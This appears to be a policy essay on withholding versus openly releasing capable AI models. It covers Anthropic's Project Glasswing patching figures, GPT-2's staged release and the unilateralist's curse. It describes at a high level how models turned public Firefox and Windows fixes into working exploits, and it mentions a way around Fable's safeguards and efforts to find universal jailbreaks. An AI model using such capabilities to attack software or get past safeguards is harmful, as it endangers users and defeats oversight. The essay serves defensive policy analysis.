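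### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she describes it as the gap between the leading models and those anyone can get. During this gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) earlier argued for more work on adapting society to AI, as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

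Toner thinks every buffer ends because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, as GPT-2's did. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until governments had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She rejects permanent restriction because it would become more invasive and less effective every year, but she favours delaying open release by months or years, provided that people work urgently in the meantime.

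Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide access to an ability. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, which lets defenders start before anyone announces a model. Toner judged that the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Defenders can therefore have more time than the lag between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent.

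To defend against hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not a security expert. She also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already available models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release.

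### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use the time gained by withholding Mythos Preview from general release. On 7 April 2026 it announced eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. The donation included $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation for two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation.

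In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

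The partners found flaws quickly. According to Anthropic, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot count the fixes, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without announcing it.

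Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after scanning the code with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that the company found with an early version of Mythos Preview. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. This is strong evidence that a well-staffed team can use a few weeks of early access productively. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits much better techniques for directing models and filtering their results.

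Progress was slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Claude flags a possible flaw, called a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked candidates instead. The May figures below come from Openwall (2026) and Anthropic's first progress report, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

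| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At the average rate since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws. Some of those reports are mistaken and need no patch, so the real backlog is smaller. But even if all 629 patches had been for flaws that Anthropic reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no patch more than five months later.

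In May Anthropic said that open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. By then they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average presumably leaves out the other 455. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said much of the difference arose because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated reporting process.

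These results suggest that the support went to the wrong stage of the work. Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits as in cash, but open-source projects turned out to be short of people who could check reports and write patches. The credits may also have eased this shortage, since many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches.

### How well did Glasswing work?

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the project since April. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidate flaws at its early pace, though it noted that many might be rejected after checking. His later assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. It counts only 217 flaws as fixed.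 That number rose by just 15 between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates.

Anthropic's total of 629 is a better measure than 217 of how much software became safer. According to Cornelißen, who runs a German website about AI, 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

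VulnCheck also reports that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so the increase shows that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice. Garrity took the increase as confirmation of his warning that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, but it does not show that anyone else had found them.

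Garrity's figures on attacks are also hard to interpret. He found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and only two had been used in known attacks. He took this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but one would also expect few attacks if maintainers fixed most of the flaws before attackers learned of them.

His criticism is strongest on the burden for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not security flaws, six were flaws of low severity, and nine were awaiting assessment, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are valid, but that figure covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms had reviewed,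 and it includes real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Programmers have checked curl unusually heavily, so it may have few serious flaws left to find.

In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that maintainers can run on request, sorting the results themselves. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked to receive all findings. Both practices work around Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by leaving more of the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time. The curl project now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it receives so many from all sources.

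Checking findings more carefully before reporting them might raise the share that maintainers fix. Cornelißen also runs a small AI scanning service, which verifies each finding and sends reproducible proof. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. He has a stake in the comparison, and 120 reports are far easier to check than 38,000, but his results are a reason to judge such projects by the number of fixes rather than findings.

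### When a fix reveals the flaw

A patch protects users only once they have installed it. Until then it can help attackers, because anyone who compares the repaired code with the old version can see what was wrong. This used to take an expert a lot of time, but Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 showed how little effort it now takes.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test, in which the model had up to 48 hours per attempt and only information available when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attack took 12 hours. Someone who opened a malicious web page would have exposed the files on their computer.

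The $1,000 or so per version covers only the computing for each attack after the researchers had built their test environment. They spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work and about as much on Google's Chrome, where they did not succeed. They did not regard that failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, and they made no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

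A model can turn software fixes into attacks even when the source code is secret. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could produce eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to Windows, whose code is not public. A flaw with a published fix that most users haven't installed may be more dangerous for a while than one nobody knows about. Each Glasswing patch therefore has to reach users, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not show how widely people have installed them.

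Users are often slow to install patches. Infosecurity magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If a maintainer writes a patch in two weeks and an organisation takes three more months to install it, the flaw is closed after three and a half months, just within a four-month lag. If the flaw report first waits two months for review, the total is five and a half months, which is too late.

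Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to deploy and shortening the time between writing and delivering them. Firefox and Chrome now deliver updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of its usual 90, to deal with serious flaws before it publishes the technical details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers to act before attackers find the flaw, but it could expose users whose maintainers or employers can't move that fast. To protect people who are slow to update, Mozilla usually keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after shipping a fix.

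Defenders with the best closed models can stay ahead of attackers with open ones only if they keep scanning for flaws, even in well-maintained software. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, so Mozilla's large clean-up in April had not removed everything an open-weight model could find. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October. In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

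### Why biology is harder

Software developers can run a withheld model on their own code, find the flaws an attacker would find, and send fixes to millions of machines. Defenders can't protect people from a new virus this way. In a July 2026 post published by Anthropic, Amodei writes that he fears capable models could help attackers quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, and that defending against such viruses would take several years at best.

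His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The first vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most people took much longer. In a deliberate attack, vaccine developers might not know which virus to prepare for until people were ill. Even if they did, a delay of four to seven months would not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

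Other defences are quicker. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is, which requires no new drug or clinical trial. Toner includes this kind of screening among the measures to expand during a buffer, and Greenblatt also favoured it. Companies that already screen could plausibly update their lists and check customers more strictly within a few months.

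Closing every gap in DNA screening would probably take more than a few months. An attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, so full coverage may require laws in many countries. Screening also does not stop someone who already has a sample, and a state could make its own DNA. A few months of work on screening could therefore make an attack harder for amateurs without doing much to stop the most capable actors.

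Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and expanding systems that detect outbreaks. Masks work against many airborne diseases, so governments can buy them before anyone knows which virus will spread. She also wants investment in vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, but that research is unlikely to finish within a single buffer. If a developer withholds a model because of biological risk, a short delay will therefore probably produce fewer new defences than it would against hacking. The delay still postpones the risk, and a longer one would help more.

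### The case for giving defenders the model

Withholding a model also keeps it from most defenders. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations chosen by Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At most about one in a thousand of them had the model.

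The Glasswing partners protect many others, since a patch from Microsoft can reach every Windows user. But a hospital or small company may depend on programs written by its own staff, which no Glasswing partner will scan. These organisations had to look for flaws with weaker tools while they waited for access. The safeguards on a hosted model can also block defenders who do have access, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

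Defenders who rely on a hosted model can suddenly lose access to it, a risk they avoid if they run their own copy of an open-weight model. On 12 June 2026, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. The government then placed Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both products because compliance was so complicated, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

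Some security specialists also think restriction is no longer the right focus. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit these abilities to benign users. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe also wants to move beyond the debate about denying attackers the best models.

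Supporters of withholding the model can reply that open-source projects already had more reports than they could handle, and that giving thousands more people a model that finds flaws would have made that worse. This argument is much weaker for companies that maintain their own code. They patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public model less capable than Mythos, and a better model might have helped them find more. Withholding the model therefore mainly hurt defenders who had the staff to fix what they found.

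### The July 2026 letter

The dispute became public after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, and on 24 July 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open weights. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. It also argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them.

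Four of the original signatories, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, were Glasswing launch partners and argued for wider access although they already had Mythos. Google and OpenAI signed later but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Several signatories have commercial interests in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run them.

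Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic reported that he thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models to settle such questions before release.

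Experience supports some of the letter's claims. Mozilla's results suggest that defenders benefit from stronger models. Mozilla did not need the weights, but Hugging Face's investigators did. The hole in Fable's safeguards supports the claim that closed models can fail too. But the record of open-source patching gives little reason to think that more people finding flaws will lead to more repairs, at least while maintainers are short of time.

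There is little evidence on safeguards. The Epoch AI researchers triggered no safeguards when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, but this shows only that one open model and its hosts lacked effective protection. The researchers did not test whether outsiders with access to a model's weights could design better safeguards over time.

Nobody has tested the central claim, that broad access helps one side more than the other overall. The Firefox study measured a specific benefit to attackers, and Mozilla's clean-up showed a specific benefit to defenders, but the two results cannot be combined into a net effect. Amodei's claim about biology is also untested. The tests he proposes could show whether a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, but not how quickly governments and vaccine makers would respond, and his comparison depends on both.

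Lambert, who supports open models, tried to judge the claim from events. In early autumn he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents but no disaster, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible change. Then so many critical flaws were reported in October that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead.

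By late August, Mozilla and the Glasswing partners had spent more than four months repairing software, so attackers with GLM-5.3 faced better-defended targets than attackers with an open Mythos would have faced in April. The calm after GLM-5.3's release therefore does not show that an open Mythos would have been harmless in April. It could mean that the delay worked or that it was unnecessary. October is just as hard to interpret, because a surge in reported flaws can come from defenders finding them first or from attackers using them.

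## Does holding a model back change what other developers do?

A delay lasts only until somebody publishes an equivalent model, so its length depends partly on what other developers decide. The norms argument is that withholding a model can influence those decisions. If developers get used to delaying a mildly risky model, consulting outsiders and telling rivals about their concerns, they will be more willing to do the same with a dangerous one. The argument holds only if other developers follow the example and keep following it when doing so requires greater sacrifices.

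In March 2019, staff from OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together, organised a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss publication norms. The guests did not agree on whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. But *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, reports that one guest, who had designed the review process at a major company's laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check.

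### Connor Leahy's reversal

The clearest case of the norms argument changing a decision is Connor Leahy's. In June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) estimates that the work took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him free use of its AI chips, which he later valued at about $43,000. He had never used those chips or built this type of model before. He had already published a smaller version of his copy, which was slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released by then. He said he would publish the full one on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

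Leahy told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also said that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, and that putting something off limits made it more enticing to a hacker like him. His account is direct evidence for Clark's suspicion that withholding the model encouraged people to copy it.

Leahy emailed OpenAI about his plan, and by the next day he was talking to Clark and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, mentioning Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. After the conversation, Leahy was more worried about the harm but still inclined to publish.

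Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris granted that publishing the model would do little direct harm. But he argued that OpenAI was trying to establish a norm of caution before anyone built far more powerful systems, whose developers might need time to make them safe. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm. He said the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem.

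The copy turned out to be poor. In his *Addendum*, Leahy reported that its perplexity (where higher is worse) was 2.3 to 12.7 times GPT-2's on three standard tests. He had not noticed earlier because he had made beginner's mistakes in testing it, such as mixing training data with test data. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February.

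Publishing the copy would therefore have given abusers very little, and Leahy knew this by the time he announced his decision. The case can't show that the same argument would restrain someone who had a working equivalent. Leahy did give up a chance to improve the copy, though. He believed its faults were easy to fix and was tempted to fix them, but stopped. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought Leahy could have got far better results with another month and more money. Leahy also thought someone else could use less computing by starting from his copy.

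### Who else held back in 2019

Several developers delayed their own models after OpenAI's announcement, and others published.

| Developer | What it withheld | Reason it gave, or that others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Any model larger than OpenAI's public versions | It had borrowed heavily from OpenAI's work and expected OpenAI to publish soon |
| Grover team | Its largest model, except from researchers who applied | Some other researchers considered such models dangerous |
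| AI21 Labs, Israel | Anything above 345 million parameters | Respect for colleagues, though it thought the risk overstated |
| Nvidia | The weights of a model with 8.3 billion parameters, but not the code | Fear of bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee |
| Brown University students | Nothing | Replication was easy, and publishing would help defenders |
| Salesforce | Nothing | Other researchers could check the work and study defences |

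Few of these developers seem to have held back because they shared OpenAI's fears. That gives some support to the norms argument, since a norm adds nothing if people follow it only when they already agree that a model is dangerous. But the developers gave up little, because they expected to wait only a few months. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wrote in May 2019 that his company was aligning itself with OpenAI, but by 2026 he was arguing that open models were the fastest way to equip defenders.

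The Grover team disagreed with OpenAI but still followed it in limiting access to its largest model. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers wrote that this model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious abuser could build a bigger one. He argued that withholding such models might worsen the threat by hampering research on defences. His team therefore shared the largest Grover with more than 30 research groups. He told Shevlane that releasing it to everyone immediately might "rub people the wrong way". He was also unhappy that his team had made its own rules for access, because the next team might choose different ones. He called for shared norms.

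In August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible", and that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later the Brown students published one. Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output users could control more easily. Each release gave the next developer a reason to stop waiting. The Grover team then released its largest model to everyone, explaining on its *Grover* page that this could do little harm now that other large models were public.

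Salesforce had considered the norm before breaking it. Its researchers consulted the Partnership on AI, published an analysis of the social effects, and asked users not to use the model to promote violence or hate. They also argued that voluntary restraint by scientists was not enough to control misuse. The public debate thus changed how Salesforce released its model but did not prevent the release.

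Google supplied free computing to Leahy and the Brown students. One of the students, Gokaslan, believed that Google wanted research papers showing off its chips, and he said that its staff asked the students to release their model quietly. In January 2020 Google withheld the weights of its own chatbot, citing concerns about safety and bias. Developers had begun to discuss whether to publish weights, but Google was still helping outsiders train models that they might publish.

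Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success, because four to seven months passed before anyone could download a similar model. He thinks companies can follow a norm of staged release more easily than universities, since a company can order its researchers not to publish. But many researchers work where no one can give that order. At one large AI conference in 2020, nearly 500 organisations contributed papers, and more than half of the papers had only academic authors.

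### The unilateralist's curse

When many groups can publish the same thing, one mistaken group is enough to release it, even if every group means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good. Each of *N* groups has the model and will publish only if it judges that publication is safe. If each group has an independent probability *p* of judging wrongly, then:

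probability that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five groups each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release the model, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%. The outcome depends on the most optimistic group, whose estimate of the release's value is especially likely to be too high.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept the secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it is too early to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

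The unilateralist's curse is a reason to coordinate. Bostrom and colleagues propose that groups share their evidence and reasoning, as Leahy did when he asked for objections before publishing. If this reduced each group's chance of error from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of the five groups publishes would fall from 41% to about 10%.

Groups that can't talk to each other can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. A group that is about to publish should ask why others with the same model have not, and allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this correction for a simple case, where the true value of acting and each group's error both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two groups, each should act only if its own estimate of the value is above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

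The same calculation also supports the replication argument. If one of the five groups withholds the model, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will publish it. With twenty others, the chance is 88%, so the first group's restraint will probably only delay publication. OpenAI, for example, had no authority over the groups that replicated GPT-2. One group's restraint therefore matters less as more groups become able to publish, unless it also makes the others more careful.

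Real groups' errors are not independent, because the groups read the same papers and talk to one another. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 10% however many groups there were. Some groups also believe in openness on principle, so they may publish regardless of what the others say.

Too much deference would create the opposite problem. If any of the five groups could veto a release, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one would block a safe release 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as a form of the curse. One remedy is to set a deadline for objections, as Leahy did.

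### After GPT-2

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights in 2020 and sold access through a service instead of repeating the staged release. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months because of worries about AGI. The employee also said that the service began as an internal research tool, until staff realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before and, according to VentureBeat, also received an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Shevlane treats the service as both a business strategy and a way to prevent misuse, since both required OpenAI to control access.

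Solaiman, who reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022, found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models. OpenAI's example may have spread, but commercial interest could also explain the pattern, because powerful models are the most expensive to train and the easiest to sell. AI21 Labs, for example, copied OpenAI's restraint in 2019 out of respect. It later trained a model like GPT-3 and charged for access, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

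The better evidence for the norm comes from cases where developers withheld a model without a commercial reason to do so. The Grover team had no product to protect and wanted others to use its work, but still withheld its largest model from the public for nearly four months. Such cases are harder to find after 2020, because a company that sells access to its models has a reason to keep even the harmless ones private.

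An open equivalent of GPT-3 took two years to appear, which Shevlane attributes mainly to the amount of computing and engineering the model required. Those requirements limited how many groups could build it, and so how many had to agree to withhold it. The delay is therefore not good evidence that other developers were showing restraint.

EleutherAI was one group that tried. Leahy co-founded it in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and it published a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in 2022. According to InfoQ (2021), Leahy defended the first partly by arguing that such models were simple to build. In a statement for the US Senate, EleutherAI's Stella Biderman wrote that the group's founders thought OpenAI had stifled research by not releasing GPT-3.

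Leahy told Shevlane that researchers needed to understand GPT-3 thoroughly because its successors could be very risky. EleutherAI likewise argued that publishing a large model would benefit society by enabling more safety research. In 2019 Leahy had withheld a weak model out of concern about future systems, and the same concern now led him to publish stronger ones. The norms argument shows that restraint can prepare people for dangerous models, but studying weaker models might prepare them better, so the argument does not settle which of his choices was right.

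Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, but a leak of the weights cut the first stage short. By 2026 the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were regularly publishing weights, so a general norm against publishing powerful models had not spread. Some smaller precautions had spread. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with security partners before publishing it, and Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at writing exploits. The two companies may have been following OpenAI's or Anthropic's example, but they could also have wanted to reassure customers or governments. Commercial success seems to have influenced release policies more than restraint did. Baidu, for example, followed DeepSeek towards open models.

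### Is a harmless model worth the trouble?

Critics can object that norms restrain only careful developers, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem. This objection is strongest when careless developers can build the model without help. Most of the people who copied GPT-2 in 2019 needed help. Leahy had basically given up on the full model because his chips lacked the memory, until Google offered him a more powerful machine. A single cautious supplier could have stopped him, whatever he thought about norms. Careful developers who are well ahead can also gain time by holding a model back, even if no one follows their example.

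A mildly risky model may also be a poor choice for starting a norm. A developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it has made a breakthrough. Shevlane found that many researchers already resented companies for taking too much credit, and so heard OpenAI's warning as boasting. Progress in AI usually comes in small steps, which makes it hard to show that one model has crossed a threshold that earlier ones had not. Salesforce and the Brown students were the kind of developers OpenAI needed to persuade.

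Early warnings can also damage the credibility of later ones. Looking back in 2024, Clark compared the difficulty to that of financial traders, who may foresee an event but rarely get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). A supporter of the norm can reply that OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. A developer that admits its uncertainty loses less credibility if the danger proves small, but it may also persuade fewer people to wait.

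In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt objects to fighting early releases for the sake of precedent, partly on political grounds. He argues that campaigners would be starting "big fights" over a demand they did not much believe in. He also argues that winning would achieve little, partly because he thinks large companies or governments are somewhat unlikely to want to publish weights once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves unaided.

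His objection applies less to developers that delay their own models. Shlegeris persuaded a student who had asked for counterarguments, in one conversation and without campaigning against anyone. Greenblatt's prediction is also open to doubt. Since he made it, Moonshot has published a model that performs about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking networks. Hacking is not one of the abilities he named, but Moonshot's decision suggests that a developer may publish a model even when a rival considered a similar one too dangerous to release.

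Greenblatt prefers pressing companies to keep their safety commitments. Critics can do this without claiming that a particular model is dangerous, because they only have to show that the company broke a commitment. This pressure doesn't work on companies that never made such a commitment.

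## How do laboratories that restrict access take rivals into account?

From the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected rivals to match the model. It used this expectation to justify both holding the model back and hurrying. If attackers will soon have an equivalent, a developer has reason to keep its own model from them in the meantime and to get it to defenders quickly. These aims conflict when the only way to reach most defenders is to release the model to everyone.

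### Why Mythos Preview went to selected organisations

Early training results suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. When tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, Anthropic concluded that broad access could speed up attacks as well as defence, and limited access to a small number of partners. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

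Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It had first tried the model with an even smaller group, whose feedback he called "overwhelmingly clear". Because Anthropic didn't cancel a planned product, it is hard to estimate how much revenue it gave up.

Nor did Anthropic's own safety rules require the restriction, which was the best known of 2026. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, Anthropic judged that the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research all remained low. It said that the decision to limit access did not come from the policy, so it could have decided differently without breaking any commitment.

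### How long Anthropic expected rivals to need

Anthropic's staff published three forecasts in two months.

| Date | Forecast | Implied period |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Other companies release similar models in 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| 22 May | Models at the level of Mythos become widely available in 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| 2 June | Many other companies have such models in 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |

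The arrival of GPT-5.5 soon showed that the April forecast was much too slow. Axios had reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. The May forecast by Cheng and colleagues was closer, since comparable open-weight models arrived between late August and November.

Anthropic also changed the conclusion it drew from these forecasts. In April it warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers with no commitment to using them safely, and it presented Project Glasswing as an urgent attempt to use the model for defence first. At that time, Anthropic treated replication by others mainly as a reason to give defenders a head start, and therefore to limit access.

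By June, the prospect of rival models had also become a reason for speed. Anthropic wrote that rivals could release such models without safeguards against misuse, and that it was working as quickly as it could to make the same abilities safely available to everyone. It did not propose dropping safeguards to get there first. But a company that expects careless competitors within a year has less time to test its safeguards and more reason to accept imperfect ones.

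### From Mythos to Fable

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the release came less than three months after Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

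According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Anthropic's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, and it aimed to make such methods difficult to find and to catch people using them.

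The standard therefore shifted between April and June, from safeguards that block the most dangerous answers to safeguards that usually block them, backed by monitoring. The new standard may well be sensible, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently do better, but it is lower than the one the company seemed to be setting on 2 June.

For later models, Anthropic kept a restricted version alongside the public one.

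| Released | Restricted version | Who could use it | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | None |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences | Fable 5.1 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations with restricted access | Fable 5.2 |

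Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the September arrangement. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's programme for security professionals, instead of waiting for the company to choose them. This partly addresses the complaint that restriction leaves out most defenders, but it does not help those who cannot send their data to a hosted service.

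### The US order of June 2026

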